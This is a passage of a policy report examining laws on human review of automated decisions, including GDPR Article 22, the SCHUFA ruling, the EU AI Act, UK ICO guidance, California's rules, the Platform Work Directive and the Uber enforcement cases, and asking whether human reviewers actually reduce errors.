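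Democracies limit terms of office, divide power and let courts intervene so that they don't have to rely on finding perfect rulers. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux applies this approach to human oversight through six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. In a benefits office, this could mean that reviewers give reasons, serve fixed terms and decide important cases together. It could also mean that no single body both runs and approves the system, and that claimants can go to court.

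The principles come from democratic theory, and Laux does not test them. Some have known limits. Collective decisions help only if the members judge independently, and frequent rotation could remove reviewers just as they learn where the software fails. But distrust is a useful starting point because it raises the question of who will notice if the overseers stop doing their job.

### Canada's impact assessments and the Dutch register

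Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes some way towards Green's first stage. It requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire that places a system on one of four levels of impact, and to publish the result. A person must make the final decision when the impact is high or very high. Green counts this requirement among the policies that assume human discretion works.

Departments complete the questionnaire themselves. Under the original rules, only systems at the highest level needed approval from ministers, so most never went through anything like Green's democratic vote. Coverage also seems thin. A 2024 register by researchers led by Joanna Redden listed 303 automated tools in Canadian government, while the federal government had published fewer than 30 assessments. Many of the tools probably did not need one, because the directive excludes older systems and those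 that play no part in decisions about people. But a citizen could not tell from the published assessments which tools were exempt and which had been missed.

The assessments do make some design choices visible. Canada's immigration department, for example, has explained that its software for sorting visitor visa applications can approve some applicants' eligibility, but only officers can refuse an application. Officers may still be more suspicious of applications the software does not approve. The department might have chosen this design without the directive. There seems to be no documented case in which a published assessment led a department to abandon a system.

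The Netherlands has a national algorithm register, where public bodies describe the systems they use. This is less demanding than Canada's approach, since public bodies don't request permission through the register. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their use of AI and counted 433 systems. Only 5% were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks for more than half of the 433 systems.

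The low figure shows that voluntary transparency can miss systems, but it does not prove widespread rule-breaking, because registration was not a general legal duty at the time and many of the 433 systems were experiments or internal tools. A register entry can also mislead, as Smart Check's does.

Smart Check is the more instructive case for Green's proposal. It passed its expert reviews, but a live pilot and an official accountable to elected politicians stopped it. The register played no visible part. A law that copied only the documents would leave out the pilot and the political accountability, which were the parts that worked.

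An agency's report should include its reviewers' hit rate and false override rate, and someone outside the agency should check a sample of the underlying cases. Approval of the system should also expire. A council that has to vote again after two years can ask for the results and let the system lapse without proving that anyone did wrong.

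## What do current laws require, and is there evidence that they work?

Current laws mostly require organisations to have a person who can change an automated decision, but there is hardly any evidence that this reduces the number of wrong decisions. A law can require that a person takes part, that the person has the knowledge and authority to disagree, or that there is proof the person's checks improve the results. Lawmakers and regulators in Europe and California have been moving from the first requirement to the second. None of their main laws requires organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch and how many they add.

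### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

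Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A decision with real human involvement falls outside it, which gives organisations a reason to add a person. If software at a German bank rejects an application by itself, the bank needs one of the article's exceptions. If an employee has to approve the rejection, the article might not apply, so the rule works only if regulators and courts examine what the employee does. In guidelines endorsed in 2018, EU regulators said that token involvement does not count and asked for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

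In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority turned this standard into practical questions about the reviewer, the technology and its design, the work process, and governance. It warned that time pressure or an unclear screen can undermine a review, which fits what happened in Poland's job centres. However, an organisation could answer all the questions without testing whether its staff notice a wrong output.

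A case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, extended Article 22 to companies that leave the final decision to somebody else. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, but the company gave only general information and argued that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

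Without this ruling, SCHUFA could have said it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The ruling also makes it harder to avoid the article by having a person formally sign off on a refusal, because the score's influence matters more than who signs.

The court did not specify how strong the reliance has to be. A high agreement rate would not show whether staff relied on the score too strongly, just as it did not prove that the Spanish police were rubber-stamping. Better evidence would be loan files in which staff recorded information that the score left out and how that information affected the decision.

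In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups. By March 2026, member states' governments appeared to have removed this change from their compromise text (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The package then split, and the part on AI reached a provisional agreement in May (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). In October, Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) still described Article 22 as restricting decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

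### What the AI Act will ask of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. These duties still apply when a human reviewer is added, whereas adding one can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes that an employment system may be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision. The Commission took the same position in draft guidance in 2026.

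Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

The Act also requires that the reviewer be able to stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. But awareness may not help much, since teaching people about the bias had mixed results in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation.

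Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Before first using a system, public bodies and some private deployers must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, but they don't have to test that oversight on their own staff.

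Under this division of duties, a provider could design an excellent screen, but the bank using it could give staff 20 seconds per application. A bank could also allow plenty of time but buy software that hides the evidence staff need. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a target for the share of errors reviewers must catch.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little if both people mistake the same resemblance for a match. The Act allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a wrong match can do great harm in these fields.

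It is unclear whether "effectively" in Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to prove that oversight works. European standards bodies have been working on a technical standard for logging, transparency and human oversight that could settle this. Once the standard was officially recognised, providers that followed it would be legally presumed to comply. It was still a draft in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because standards were late.

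The duties for uses such as hiring and credit were originally due to start in August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records that negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to set new, fixed dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for these uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as some medical devices. There can therefore be no evidence yet of how well companies comply or whether the duties reduce errors.

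### The UK moves from prohibition to safeguards

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but changed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old law prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with narrow exceptions. The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that since 5 February 2026, organisations have been able to make such decisions if they tell people about them and let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

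One argument for this approach is that it gives employers less reason to pretend that a person makes the decisions. An employer that cannot afford to read every application can admit that software rejects people and offer the safeguards, instead of paying a manager to click through the rejections. The argument against it is that the main protection now depends on people asking for it, and many never do.

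The line between the two kinds of decision is still meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, proposed a test for it in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
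- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of their involvement. Designing the system or entering data into it does not count as involvement. Occasional spot checks are not enough either, so a business that moved from reading every case to sampling a tenth, as Utah's prescribing pilot does in its last stage, would be making solely automated decisions in the rest. UK law allows this with safeguards, while in the EU the business would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

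The criteria roughly correspond to causal power and epistemic access, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective reviewer. None of the criteria directly concerns exhaustion, workload or targets that reward speed. The test can also require very little of the reviewer. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but a manager who looks only at the clocking-in data cannot tell whether the clock was wrong or the employee had permission to arrive late.

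The definition of a decision may leave another gap. The ICO does not count it as a decision when a system automatically applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency running something like Robodebt might argue that averaging a year's income is such a rule. The ICO would have a good reply, since it says a decision about benefit entitlement has a legal effect, but a claimant would still have to wait for the argument to be settled.

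The ICO also distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* describes intervention as a review that could change the decision. An employer cannot claim that its hiring process has meaningful human involvement just because a rejected candidate may ask for a review.

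The guidance still appears to be in draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version would follow in the summer, but the ICO's *Technology* page later gave the date as winter 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), which the Information Commission published on 13 November, still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027.

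The November report applies a similar approach to AI agents that run advertising campaigns. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* explains that an organisation should do more than review a campaign's results afterwards. The organisation should know the agent's goals, what personal data the agent can use, what it may do, and where a person can step in.

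### California's definition and the EU's rules for platform work

California's privacy regulator has adopted a definition of human involvement that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. If a business makes significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing without such a reviewer, it must give notice, explain its use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

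California's test is a capacity test, and it is clearer than many others because it requires analysis as well as authority. But it applies more narrowly than the SCHUFA ruling. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, but the regulator dropped that part in 2025. A score that a trained loan officer analyses and then nearly always follows would probably fall outside California's rules, but it could count as an automated decision in the EU if the officer relied on it strongly enough.

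The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than either, though only for people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their systems, with competence, training and the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing this job, which addresses the fear of blame that discouraged Polish counsellors from disagreeing with their software.

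Platforms must also evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, they must act, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use. This comes closer than the other laws to requiring proof that oversight works. But a platform could meet the requirement by studying pay and working hours without finding out whether its reviewers stop wrongful suspensions.

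| Rule | Applies from | What it demands | Must organisations measure whether reviewers reduce errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Meaningful involvement, or an exception with safeguards | No |
| UK reform | February 2026 | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards | No |
| Platform Work Directive | December 2026, through national laws | Human decisions on suspensions, and capable and protected reviewers | Not directly, but they must evaluate effects on workers |
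| California's rules | January 2027 | Ability to interpret, analyse and change, or notice and other rights | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Capable reviewers and a system they can oversee | Not expressly |

A reviewer can meet the capacity requirements and still make decisions worse. The reviewer in the break-even example would add more errors than they corrected even if they were well trained, read every file and had full authority. Canada's federal directive, which requires a human decision when the impact is high, has the same weakness. The proposals for mandatory testing would address this weakness, but none of the laws in the table includes them.

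### What UK employers do with low scores

Some of the best evidence of how organisations behave under these laws comes from hiring. For the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the regulator spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many were probably making solely automated decisions and needed more safeguards than they seemed to have. Most of the employers thought their software was only supporting decisions, according to the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*.

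In one case, software marked candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review all the scores but concentrated on green candidates, might look at some amber ones, and only glanced at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though the manager made the final click.

A manager who works like this can catch an unsuitable candidate whom the software rated too highly, but will almost never catch a good candidate whom it rated too low. The employer's records still show that a person acted on every application. Lack of time can explain this. If the software rates 700 of 1,000 candidates red, spending two minutes on each of the 700 would take 23 hours.

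The ICO says that employers must either ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate or apply the safeguards for automated decisions. Employers that do neither treat candidates in the same competition differently, because a manager assesses the successful ones while software alone rejects others.

These findings come from voluntary conversations rather than an audit, and the ICO does not say how many of the employers fell short. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than others, in which case the problem is probably more common elsewhere. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals reported fully automating rejections. Neither the conversations nor the survey show how many good candidates were wrongly rejected.

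Pressure from the regulator can at least change procedures. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations. Nobody seems to have checked whether their managers now notice more of the software's mistakes.

### Uber's suspended drivers

The cases against the ride-hailing company Uber show how a court can examine a human review that looks real on paper. Drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud sued in Amsterdam. In 2021 a lower court accepted that Uber's staff had reviewed the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found the human role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had to show what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had and did not do so.

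A later case concerned decisions that, according to the Dutch data protection authority, were made without human involvement. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through the app.

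Uber disputes the findings and plans to appeal. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations and describes the fraud suspensions as usually brief. Uber also argues that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud.

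The fine was the second-largest so far under the GDPR, which gives other companies a strong reason to involve a person in similar decisions. But enforcement was slow. The incidents took place from 2018 to 2022 and the drivers complained in 2020, but the decision came in August 2026. The fine does not compensate the drivers, and a digital-rights group that helped them is preparing a class action.

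It is also hard to tell how many of the suspensions were mistaken. A driver suspended without human involvement may still have committed fraud, and human reviewers may have suspended innocent drivers. The breach was in how Uber made the decisions, so the authority could establish it without working out how many were wrong. That makes the law easier to enforce, but even a successful case may provide little evidence about whether human review would have protected the drivers.

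### What official figures measure

The ICO's assessment of its draft guidance shows how little anyone knows about the effects of these rules. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported making automated decisions in 2024, compared with 10% of large firms. The ICO suggests that the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Its findings on recruitment suggest that the figure could also be low because employers make automated decisions without recognising them.

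The figures for finance have a similar problem. The assessment reports that 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, but that only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. The law counts a decision as automated only if it lacks meaningful human involvement. The 55% must therefore include many uses in which a person takes part, so it doesn't show how many decisions the law covers.

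Among organisations that use AI, 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. Most organisations therefore think somebody is checking, but these figures do not measure how long the checks take or how many errors they catch. The employers who mistook their automated rejections for human decisions could have given the same answers.

The ICO expects its guidance to do more good than harm, but its financial estimates are mostly about compliance. Reading the guidance would cost an organisation about £111. Businesses could save £4.7 million a year on legal advice, although the ICO's assessment notes in a footnote that this saving comes from the Act, not the guidance. The ICO did not quantify the wrong decisions avoided. It considers any reduction in harm only weakly attributable to the guidance, because the result depends mainly on how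 organisations apply the law.

No published study seems to compare error rates before and after any of these laws took effect. The Platform Work Directive may offer the best chance of one, because member states rarely put a directive into practice at the same time. Researchers could have independent investigators re-examine random samples of account suspensions from countries that already require a human decision and countries that do not yet, and compare what share were wrong.
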